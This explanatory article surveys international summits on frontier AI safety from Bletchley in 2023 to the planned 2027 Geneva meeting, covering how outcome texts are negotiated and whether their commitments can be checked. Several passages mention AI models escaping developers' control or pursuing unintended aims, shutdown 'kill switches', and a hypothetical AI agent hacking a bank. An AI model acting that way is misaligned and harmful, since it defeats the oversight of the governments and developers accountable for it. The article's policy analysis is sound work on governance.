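# International summits on frontier AI safety and whether the public can check them

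## Which meetings count as AI safety summits

An AI safety summit is a meeting at which governments discuss the dangers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, usually with people from the companies that build them. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have since hosted others, and Switzerland will host the next in 2027. These meetings, each led by its host country, form the AI Summit series. Governments also met on the subject outside the series in 2026. The United Nations (UN) held or co-hosted three meetings between July and November, and President Emmanuel Macron of France called another at the Élysée Palace.

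These meetings have produced declarations, calls, chairs' summaries and lists of company promises, but no treaty. These documents are known collectively as outcome texts. The promises in them are voluntary commitments, meaning they are made publicly and carry no legal penalty if broken.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with those about to match or pass them. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and operate a web browser, whereas a narrow one does a single job, such as reading X-rays. Which models count as frontier changes as new ones appear. The models that led the field when delegates met at Bletchley in 2023 are now far behind, and a promise made that year about "frontier AI" covers systems that nobody at the meeting had seen. In the United States, the process for deciding which models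 qualify is partly secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models", according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a Brookings Institution briefing.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of mass casualties or worse. Summit texts mostly describe two sources of this risk, people using a model to do great damage and a model escaping its developers' control. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signed at the Élysée in November 2026 and published online in full by the Dutch government, lists misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also lists loss of control arising from models that act with growing autonomy or pursue aims their developers did not intend.

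The boundary is open to dispute. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, described three major threats to the Security Council in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The third, concentration of power, is not measured in casualties and does not fit the definition neatly. At the same meeting, Clement Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, warned against fear-based narratives and said the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else.

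An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models, often before their release. Britain launched one at the time of the Bletchley meeting and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Tanner and colleagues report that in May 2026 the American centre announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, adding to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institutes matter to summits because few other government bodies can test a model to check a company's statements about it.

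An intergovernmental summit is a meeting of governments to which at least some send leaders or ministers, who can speak for their states. To count as an AI safety summit, a meeting should also include at least three governments and have catastrophic risk from frontier AI among its declared subjects. The minimum of three is a choice, since diplomats also call a meeting of two presidents a summit. Excluding such meetings has a drawback, which the second hard case below shows.

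### What a summit is not

At a treaty conference, such as the one in Rome that agreed the statute of the International Criminal Court in 1998, delegates negotiate a text that will legally bind their states once enough of them have signed and ratified it. A summit text needs no ratification, so governments can agree one in weeks and drop it just as fast. Before the Bridgetown summit of November 2026, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, said of the framework up for discussion there, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and the summit's organisers planned no negotiated outcome, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a reprint of a UN News report.

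The AI Summit series has no standing international body behind it, meaning an organisation whose members and mandate continue between meetings. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is such a body. It has 40 members and a three-year remit, and it reports every year. China is building another, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and Tanner and colleagues count 29 countries that have signed the agreement to establish it.

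Industry gatherings are harder to separate out because many are called summits and many attract ministers. The AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva, which the UN's telecommunications agency organises, covered subjects from deepfakes to quantum computing in July 2026. Chinese officials promised more than 1,400 guests, over 140 forums and over 300 product debuts at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai the same month. That makes it a trade fair, but the Chinese foreign ministry was among the organisers and a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance took place alongside it.

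Some intergovernmental meetings on AI fall outside the definition because they are not about catastrophic risk. In June 2026 the United States gathered partners in Washington for its Pax Silica initiative, which concerns supply chains for chips and critical minerals. The United States and 34 other nations signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth. The G7 leaders' summit at Évian, also in June, comes closer to meeting the definition. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to a working lunch with the leaders, but AI was one item on a broad agenda, and the talks about it centred on supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure.

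### The meetings, 2023 to 2027

| Date | Place | Host | Participants | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | 28 countries, the EU, companies, researchers | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul and online | South Korea, United Kingdom | Governments, the EU, companies | Seoul Declaration; safety commitments by 16 companies |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | France, with India as co-chair | Governments, companies, civil society | Joint statement, without US or UK signature |
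| February 2026 | New Delhi | India | Governments, companies, civil society | Delhi Declaration |
| 6–7 July 2026 | Geneva | United Nations | All UN members invited, plus companies and civil society | First Global Dialogue; debate on the UN panel's report |
| 23 September 2026 | New York | UN Security Council, under France's presidency | Council members, three company heads, Bengio | Briefings and national statements |
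| 9 November 2026 | Élysée, Paris, and online | France | About 50 leaders, executives and experts | Paris Call |
| 23 November 2026 | Bridgetown and online | Barbados, United Nations | More than 250 delegates | Bridgetown Call to Action |
| May 2027 | New York | United Nations | All UN members invited | Second Global Dialogue (planned) |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva | Switzerland | To come | Fifth meeting of the AI Summit series (planned) |
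| 2027 | United Kingdom | UK presidency of the G20 | G20 members | Agreement on AI principles (sought) |

The Paris and New Delhi summits belong in the table mainly because they continue the series, and their hosts inherited promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. A table limited to meetings devoted to catastrophic risk would exclude both. The British called their meeting the AI Safety Summit, but the word "safety" then dropped out of the title. France held an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit, and the agenda widened along with the name. The wider programme in Paris ran from 6 to 11 February, according to the French government's *FRANCE 2030* (2025), and much of the news it made was about money. At a later hearing in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, one speaker recalled that Macron had announced €109 billion of private investment for France and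 that the European Union was to mobilise €200 billion. New Delhi was the first meeting of the series in the Global South. *Building Momentum*, published by Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that held an event there, includes multilingual models and ownership of infrastructure among its takeaways, as well as monitoring.

The Global Dialogue raises a similar doubt. The UN General Assembly created it by resolution and has so far mandated only one further session after Geneva, which makes it more like a short series than a standing body. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of its four themes. In the consultations beforehand, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments gave priority to building their own capacity, while most other groups gave priority to safety. The United States sent a White House adviser to speak and otherwise took part at working level. Accounts of attendance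 differ. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states sat at the same table, whereas La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), a Swiss agency report, gives a figure of several thousand people from more than 170 countries. The difference is probably because some states that had a seat did not attend.

The Security Council is a standing body, but the table includes its meeting of 23 September because France, which held the Council's rotating presidency that month, called it specially, at a high level and on this subject (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the members alongside Bengio. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide its own controls and any international dialogue to remain intergovernmental.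 Two months earlier in Geneva, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for some forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, had asked for processes in which companies, researchers and civil society take a genuine part. Russia's condition would exclude most of the meetings in the table, because they include participants from outside government.

The two November meetings pass the test easily, but the "participants" column is a poor guide to who agreed to what. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the Élysée discussion, but the United States did not sign the Paris Call. Neither did China, Google or Meta, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, a report for The Next Web. At Bridgetown, where the organisers had expected about 150 people, 谭 (2026), in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, counted more than 250 from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities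 and civil society. The summit issued a call to action, and its main request was for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

The Swiss government has chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for the 2027 summit and put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out the summit's aims. The government expects to spend about six million francs and says sponsors will have no influence, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20, the group of large economies, as Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported on the evening of the Élysée meeting. Three weeks later, the UK Prime Minister's Office named the plan the Manchester Compact in *We need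 to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). If the G20 talks are mainly about trade and finance, with AI as one item among many, they, like Évian, will not count as an AI safety summit.

### Two hard cases

On 17 September 2026 King Charles III met AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland, the headquarters of his charity, The King's Foundation. The guests included Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google DeepMind chair Demis Hassabis and OpenAI chief financial officer Sarah Friar. Buckingham Palace also expected someone from Anthropic. The subject fits an AI safety summit. The King spoke of the "existential dangers" of the technology in the wrong hands and asked: "Surely, we need sufficient means of control before it is all too late?" He asked his guests to consider the "fundamental principles" that should guide AI development, according to the Associated Press' *King Charles meets artificial intelligence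 leaders as safety concerns swirl* (2026), which quotes a transcript of his opening remarks.

The Dumfries House meeting was a private gathering, although it resembled a safety summit more than some meetings in the table do, because a head of state hosted it, the leading companies attended and the topic was catastrophic risk. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attended, but he had no foreign counterpart to negotiate with, and a British monarch cannot commit ministers to a policy. The meeting may have influenced the executives who came, but no state made a commitment there.

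The summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in the same month, by contrast, brought two governments together at the highest level, and what they agreed could bind policy on both sides. But it fails the test on two counts: only two governments took part, and AI was only part of the agenda. This is a significant exclusion, because an understanding between the two would reach about nine-tenths of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the UN panel's first report, the United States has roughly 75% of that computing power and China has 15%. Neither government signed the Paris Call, though Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did. The definition picks out meetings at which many governments make promises in public. It does not rank meetings by importance, and the US-China talks are still relevant to judging what confidential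 diplomacy can achieve.

Sources can disagree on even simple facts about the meetings in the table. The text that Macron's guests agreed is a "call" in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and a "declaration" on the Dutch government's website. On 10 November the Dutch government listed nine states and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc listed six states and ten companies the same day. Late signatures alone cannot explain the difference, because the Dutch list includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which hers omits, and hers includes the Japanese company Sakana AI, which the Dutch list omits. Ten days later Gill spoke of 17 states and ten developers. Who signed is about the easiest fact to check about a summit, since the signatories wanted it known. It is harder to establish what was said before they signed, what they refused, and whether they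 have since done what they promised.

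## How a summit is convened and its text negotiated

Governments settle most of what a summit will produce before the delegates arrive. Bletchley is the clearest example, partly because the British government published a fair amount about its preparations and partly because South Korea and France modelled their own summits on it, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted. The UN's Global Dialogue instead began with a General Assembly resolution, and diplomats argued over its rules for months before it first met.

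### From a host's offer to the opening session

No organisation awards an AI summit to a country. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced one in June 2023 and sought President Joe Biden's backing to host it during a visit to Washington that month, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). Critics complained that Britain was adding another process to a crowded field, as Chatham House recalled in *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), but Britain did not need their approval. The next two hosts were chosen just as informally, and delegates knew by the time they left Bletchley that these would be South Korea and France, according to Gulf Times' *AI summit a start but global deal a distant hope*.

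The host then picks the subject, which may be the most important decision of all. In early September 2023 the UK government published five objectives for the summit in the same announcement that launched formal talks with other countries and AI companies, so foreign governments joined the talks after the subject had been set. The summit would cover two dangers of frontier AI, misuse and loss of control. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction for the public, described misinformation, bias and mass automation as better left to existing international bodies and national policies.

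British officials consulted outsiders. They held a roundtable with civil society groups, took questions on social media and arranged four workshops with partners such as the Royal Society, whose results were to "feed directly into the summit planning". That is hard to believe in full, because two of the workshops took place on 17 and 25 October, after the UK government had published the summit programme on 16 October. Still, the programme included a roundtable on election disruption, bias and inequality, so either the critics had some effect or the government never meant to limit the summit's scope strictly.

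The host also chooses the guests. Britain invited 27 countries and the EU to send ministers, and the South Korean and British hosts of the Seoul summit kept the same list, according to Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo led from the University of Oxford. The British government also capped attendance at Bletchley at about 100 people to keep the discussion focused. France's digital minister, Clara Chappaz, told a parliamentary committee that France had instead invited countries from all over the world, including those without well-known AI developers, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025).

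Sherpas, the personal representatives who prepare summits for leaders, do the next part of the work, mostly in private. Sunak appointed two for Bletchley: the technology investor Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, who had been Britain's sherpa for the G7 and the G20, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Jonathan Black*. Macron appointed Anne Bouverot to the equivalent role for the 2025 Paris summit. These envoys find out what each government will accept, and officials revise the draft until enough governments agree to it.

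The timing of the texts shows that this bargaining ends early. The Bletchley Declaration came out on 1 November, the first day of the summit. Twenty-eight countries and the EU could hardly have drafted it in a day, so their officials must have agreed the wording beforehand. In November 2026 the Élysée posted the Paris Call at 8.35 p.m. on the day of the talks, which also left little time for drafting during them. *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that Macron then told the public which priorities the participants had backed.

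Summits on other subjects work the same way. In a confidential paper on Commonwealth summits, kept in the British foreign ministry (FCO) file *Political relations between Hong Kong and Commonwealth* (1991), an official wrote that they knew of no other summit declaration without formal "prenegotiation". Bletchley was not the kind of meeting where leaders bargain through the last night. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, calling it a "summit" may have been a mistake, because the word suggests exhausted leaders arguing over text until four in the morning.

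A government can also help prepare a summit and then refuse to sign its statement. Chappaz said that Britain had been heavily involved in preparing the 2025 Paris summit, yet it did not sign the final statement. The refusal was public, but Chappaz did not tell the committee which passages British officials had tried to change or whether France had offered anything to get Britain to sign.

Finally, the host decides who attends which meetings. At Bletchley, the first day had an opening plenary, eight roundtables whose conclusions the government promised to publish, and a panel on education. On the second day, Sunak convened a small group of governments, companies and experts, while his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met other ministers to agree next steps. The small group agreed an additional statement on safety testing, according to Velasco and colleagues. It is uncertain who was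 in that group. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, attended closed leaders' meetings on the second day, but nobody acknowledged this publicly at the time, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary on the University of Southampton's website.

The government streamed the keynote speeches on 1 November. In them, ministers spoke about a declaration that was already finished. The subject and guests had been chosen and the wording negotiated beforehand. Leaders agreed on testing the next day, in a different room.

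### The UN route

Most of the bargaining over the Global Dialogue took place before it existed. In September 2024 the General Assembly agreed the Global Digital Compact, a set of principles on digital technology. The Compact included a decision to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue, but left the details for later. UN officials consulted governments in January and February 2025 and heard from other groups on 18 February. On 28 February they summarised these views in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities for the establishment* (2025) of the two bodies, cautioning that the paper did not necessarily propose language for a resolution. The UN then published numbered drafts online.

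Anyone can therefore follow a clause as it changes. The opening paragraph of the second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), mentioned the "non-military domain" only in describing the Global Digital Compact. In the third revision, of 24 June, the non-military limit applied to the resolution itself, which did "not touch" military development or use. By 17 July, in the fourth revision, it also covered the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, and this wording survived almost unchanged into the final text. Readers can see that somebody wanted military AI excluded and succeeded, but not who, because the clause names no delegation. For Bletchley, the British government released objectives, a programme and a summary of its pre-summit engagement. These are useful, but they do not let anyone trace how a sentence changed.

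The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on the AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue without a vote on 26 August 2025, after several months of negotiations in New York, as CADE noted in *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The rules are in the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a public four-page document. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside a larger UN event. Its subjects include safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, open-source models and the gap in capacity between countries. The UN must support it from existing resources, and any voluntary contributions must be public.

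All 193 governments are members, but two co-chairs identify the main topics and draft a summary afterwards. The Assembly's president picks the pair for each session, one from a richer country and one from a poorer one. For July 2026 they were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who ran six months of consultations before the session, according to Tanner and colleagues. No government has to accept the wording of a co-chairs' summary, which makes it easier to produce than a negotiated declaration but also means that it binds nobody, even politically.

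The 2027 session should involve harder bargaining. Its co-chairs are to hold consultations among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly may decide at that review whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The Dialogue has a firmer legal basis than the AI Summit series, but it could end sooner. If the consultations work like most UN negotiations, the important sessions will again take place outside the televised plenary.

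### What the scientific panel contributes

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI supplies the Dialogue with evidence. Under the resolution, the UN Secretary-General issues an open call and recommends members, and the General Assembly appoints them. Members serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are ineligible. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist.

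The panel reviews existing research and presents an annual summary report at the Dialogue. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in May 2027, will have the panel's next report as they look for common understandings. Up to twice a year, the panel's own co-chairs may also update the General Assembly and hear members' views. Between reports, the panel can publish shorter briefs on single themes. It released one on building AI capacity the day before the Bridgetown summit, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres pointed to the brief's findings on testing AI systems in local languages, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

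The panel's first report, presented in Geneva, described a problem for summit planners. Policymakers need scientific evidence, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The panel reported that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. It made no policy recommendations. The resolution calls for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and Bengio and Ressa argued that recommendations would politicise the evidence.

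The panel's restraint probably makes its report easier for rival governments to accept, but it also lets a government praise the findings without promising anything. The panel works from research that others have done, and the resolution gives it no right to examine a company's models. It is separate from the International AI Safety Report, which the host-led summit series commissioned and Bengio also leads.

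### Twenty-eight countries or 193

The best argument for letting a host choose the guests is that Britain invited China, a politically difficult decision that the Carnegie Endowment judged correct. Britain accepted that China's interests differed considerably from those of democratic countries but wanted China present when governments discussed catastrophic harm. The United States and China then signed the same declaration, along with Britain, 25 other countries and the EU.

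China is a UN member, so a universal forum would have included it without anybody taking a political risk. The smaller meeting seems to have drawn more senior representatives. Vice-President Kamala Harris represented the United States at Bletchley, whereas a White House adviser spoke for it at the Global Dialogue in Geneva, though some of that difference must come from the change of president rather than the format. The small guest list did not secure China's support for long. China attended the Seoul summit six months later but did not sign the Seoul Declaration, and the reason is not entirely clear, according to Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*. China may have been reluctant to endorse rules it saw as Western-centred. Another possible reason is the format, since the leaders' session in Seoul was again for a smaller group.

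The most striking figure in favour of universal membership comes from Guterres, who said at Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the July 2026 Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That is nearly two-thirds of them, if the estimate of just over 170 countries in Geneva is right. The figure cannot be literally true if the 2025 Paris summit drew the more than 90 countries that Velasco and colleagues expected, because only about 100 UN members could then have missed it. Guterres may have counted only formal talks on AI governance, or Paris may have drawn fewer official delegations than its organisers hoped. Guterres was also making the case for his own organisation. Even if the true count is well below 111, most of the world's governments had little part in the early summits, and only about one in seven attended Bletchley.

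Those governments bring different concerns. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said small states often have no chance to share their views on rules that affect them. Asked at Bridgetown whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier model in an emergency, she said yes, and that it had to be a condition of the sale. She also agreed that a company should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados. Governments that buy AI from abroad are more likely to raise these points than governments whose own companies sell it.

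Including everyone widens the agenda, as governments' preference for capacity-building over safety before Geneva suggests, and usually makes the text vaguer. Some participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised saw the Dialogue as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the talk abstract and the path ahead unclear. Both views may be right. A small group that includes the United States and China looks more useful for an agreement on testing the most dangerous models, but it has less claim to set conditions for countries it did not invite.

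### Proposals for a more permanent series

Velasco and colleagues published the fullest plan for the AI Summit series in February 2025, a week before the Paris meeting. Several of the 30 authors had first-hand knowledge of the process. Henry de Zoete, for instance, had led the British government's approach to Bletchley and helped negotiate the Seoul summit. Two others worked for Google DeepMind, whose commitments the summits were meant to secure. Velasco and colleagues thought the summits' improvised format had worked so far but would not last.

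| Design choice | Options considered | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Fixed rotation; competing bids; turns by region; joint hosting | Bids within a regional rotation, decided two years ahead |
| Secretariat | Host's own team; semi-permanent core team; independent secretariat | Semi-permanent core team |
| Participants | Host's choice; membership by criteria; core group plus guests; all countries | Core group for the most capable systems, wider group for public benefits |
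| Agenda | Host's choice; parallel workstreams; joint planning by three successive hosts; steering committee | Multi-year plan by successive hosts and a core-group committee |
| Frequency | Yearly with working groups; roughly six-monthly; yearly with interim meetings | Yearly with interim meetings |

Proponents of a narrower agenda argued that no other forum was devoted to the most capable AI systems. A clear scope also makes it easier to decide whom to invite and makes the talks less likely to turn into general disputes about social media. But a summit about dangers alone may look negative to countries that mainly want access to the technology, and a host that pays for the meeting wants some say over its subject. The proposal therefore had two tracks. A core group would negotiate on the most capable systems, with the leading companies present, perhaps as observers, while a broader set of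 countries discussed how AI could serve the public interest.

This compromise favours the countries already ahead. Its suggested core group has 15 countries and the EU, and none of the 15 is in Africa or Latin America. Even the exclusive Bletchley summit included Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Chile. The core group would also choose the hosts and control the agenda of the first track. The plan includes periodic reviews of the entry criteria, but an excluded country would still have to persuade the members to admit it.

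A fixed calendar sets deadlines and helps countries plan. In Seoul, for example, companies promised to present their safety frameworks at the Paris summit, which gave them a date to finish by. But frequent summits burden governments with few specialists, and six months leaves little time to carry out one set of promises before making another. The summits have not settled into a regular interval. The gap between them has grown from about six months to nine, then twelve, and will be sixteen before the Geneva summit in June 2027.

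A secretariat would help most with checking. Its staff could keep the records, support hosts with fewer resources and track promises between meetings. Nobody is now permanently employed to do any of this for the series. But a fully independent secretariat would cost money and require complicated negotiations to set up. Its location matters too. The OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy economies, already does such work for another AI partnership, but China is not a member and might not trust it. Governments would also have to give up some control, and the authors worried that leaders would lose interest in a summit they could no longer shape.

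Permanent staff who draft the texts may also keep returning to old topics. The British official who complained about Commonwealth summits in 1991 thought that the secretariat's drafts mechanically recycled such topics because individual countries lobbied for them. The core team that Velasco and colleagues preferred would avoid some of this by leaving the agenda and invitations largely to the host, but a team that depends on the host's goodwill may find it awkward to report that the host has broken a promise.

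## What the agreed texts commit governments and companies to

Most summit clauses are too imprecise for anyone to check whether governments and companies have kept them. None of the texts below creates a legal duty, but they differ a good deal in who is promising, how firmly, and whether an outsider could tell if someone broke the promise.

### Five kinds of outcome text

In a declaration, governments state shared views and intentions in their own names. Ministers do the same in a ministerial statement, which can be more substantive. In Seoul in May 2024, leaders agreed only to "note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments" that companies had made, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Their ministers then promised to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New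 commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A risk threshold is a level of risk or capability beyond which a developer should not build or release a model without further safeguards. A government that breaks either kind of text faces no penalty. If its partners or parliament notice the breach, the partners can complain and the parliament can ask questions.

A call is a request, often to parties that did not sign it. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing. National leaders signed it, starting with those of Norway and Finland, but no company did, so a company that ignores the request breaks no promise. The Bridgetown Call to Action, which asks for investment, is the same type of text.

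A chair's summary, such as the one the Global Dialogue's co-chairs write, does not bind governments. At most, others can quote a government's own remarks back to it.

A company that breaks a pledge generally risks only its reputation. However, it might face a claim under consumer or securities law if it misled customers or investors about its safety practices, and a parliament can write a pledge into statute. In both cases the penalty comes from the law, and the pledge is at most evidence.

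The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026 mixes these types. Although it is named a call, it contains promises by its signatories, which may be why the Dutch government published it as a declaration. Heads of government and chief executives both signed it. They make some promises jointly, while "policy makers" or "developers of frontier models" make others alone.

The verbs in an agreed text are usually a better guide to what signatories have promised than its title. Signatories who "commit" or "agree" to something have promised more than those who "recognise" its value, and those who only "note" it have promised nothing. The Seoul ministers "affirm our shared intent to take meaningful steps" on AI's benefits and risks, and "encourage" developers to promote accountability, according to the copy on the website of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Press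 releases tend to use stronger verbs. The British release from Seoul opens with countries agreeing "to develop shared risk thresholds", but a paragraph later it describes only an "ambition of developing proposals" for discussion before the next summit, an ambition a government could fulfil without ever accepting a threshold.

### Five questions for any clause

To judge whether anyone can check a clause, it helps to ask who will act, what they will do and by when, how anyone could tell whether they did it, and where the evidence will appear.

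In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris in February 2025. The promise specifies who must act, what they must do and by when, and anyone can look for the document on a company's website. But a commitment can be checkable without the evidence being public, as when an AI safety institute knows that a company kept its word but the public has seen nothing.

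| Text and clause | Who acts | What they do | By when | How anyone could tell | Where the evidence appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023: "identifying AI safety risks of shared concern" | 28 countries and the EU | Agree which risks worry them all | No date | An agreed list of risks | Not specified |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024: "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" | 16 companies | Stop if safeguards cannot keep risk below the company's own threshold | Whenever the case arises | Compare test results with the threshold | Framework in public; sensitive results with governments |
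| Paris statement, February 2025: "avoiding market concentration" | Nobody in particular | Not specified | No date | No measure | Not specified |
| Call for Control, September 2026: "mandatory pre-deployment testing" | Companies, none of which signed | Test models before release | No date | Test reports, or a law that requires them | Not specified |
| Call for Control, September 2026: "explore creating an international institution" | UN member states, most of which did not sign | Consider a body to set standards and enable verification | No date | A proposal or a negotiation | Not specified |
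| Paris Call, November 2026: "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control" | Developers of frontier models | Build a means of stopping a model | No date | A test in front of witnesses | Not specified |
| Paris Call, November 2026: "publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" | All signatories | Publish results in a common format | No date | Look for the results | A shared public repository, with no host yet |

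The test measures only whether somebody can check a clause, and the Bletchley declaration does badly on it. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, thezvi dismissed the declaration's language as "the usual diplomatic drek", despite considering the early summits among the most promising steps towards international coordination. But a statement of shared belief can matter a good deal even if it contains nothing to verify. The United States and China had agreed in writing that frontier AI carries serious risks, and Tech Monitor described the result as a broad commitment by 28 nations to work together on managing them.

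Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, welcomed the February 2025 statement's move away from existential threats towards a wider set of common concerns. The clause on market concentration is one example, and eTrade for all found that the statement also gave more weight to jobs and consumer protection. Readers who care most about those subjects may reasonably prefer it to Bletchley. But it does little about catastrophic risk. EPC's *The Paris Summit* found no substantial commitments on AI safety in the final text, although scientists had just completed the first full International AI Safety Report.

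The New Delhi summit of February 2026 did not change this pattern, if its French critics are right. India organised the programme around seven themes it called chakras, and CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, titled its commentary *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI").

The Call for Control has the strongest wording in the table, but the leaders who signed it were asking others to act. It calls for mandatory testing and for qualified evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks". The text that companies signed seven weeks later has much softer language on testing. Some of the leaders who signed the Call could pass a testing law at home, but they did not promise to. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and help countries in every region get access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

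### What companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments go further on risk limits than anything companies have signed at a later summit. They centre on the frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each framework should include the point at which a severe risk would be, in the UK government's summary, "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduces it, and how the company will stay below that point.

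Suppose a company decides that its models must never give someone without scientific training real help in making a chemical weapon. Tests then show that a new model does give such help, so the company trains it to refuse, adds filters, and tests it again. The company has promised not to release the model if it is still dangerous, and to stop developing it if nothing else works.

Each company chooses its own threshold, arranges the tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Tech Monitor noted at the time that the signatories had not agreed on a common and precise definition of the thresholds. They promised only to take input from trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". Two companies could therefore find the same capability in their models and make opposite decisions without either breaking its commitments.

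The other promises are about how a company runs itself. The companies said they would follow current best practice, including internal and external red-teaming, where people attack a model to find out how it can go wrong. They would also invest in cybersecurity and in protection against insider threats, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. They agreed to assign roles and "sufficient resources" to the work, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's guide to the commitments, though only the company knows what resources would be sufficient. The guide also lists promises to keep their policies up to date and to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks.

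Under the seventh commitment in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (ETO AGORA, 2024), companies will be publicly transparent about how they carry out the first six. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share withheld information with "trusted actors", such as their home government or a body it appoints.

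Withholding information that increases risk is easy to defend. If testers find a prompt that gets a model to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, publishing the prompt would help people who want to cause harm, and a government laboratory can check it instead. Withholding information for commercial reasons is harder to defend, because a company must weigh its own secrets against the benefit to society of disclosing them, and it has an obvious interest in the outcome.

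The wording is also weaker for trusted actors than for the public. The companies "will" provide public transparency, but they "should" share the rest with trusted actors. If a company finds a result too sensitive to publish and doesn't tell its government either, it can point to the word "should" when the government later asks why.

Sharing results with home governments also gives governments unequal access. OpenAI's home government is in Washington, and that of Zhipu.ai, a Chinese signatory, is in Beijing. A health ministry in Kenya that wants to know whether either company's models are safe has no claim to either set of results. The companies also did not promise to say when they had used the exemption, so an outsider reading a short framework cannot tell whether the company had little to report or sent the important part to its government. A company could state in one line that it had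 withheld a result, and who had received it, without revealing any dangerous detail.

### What the Paris Call adds

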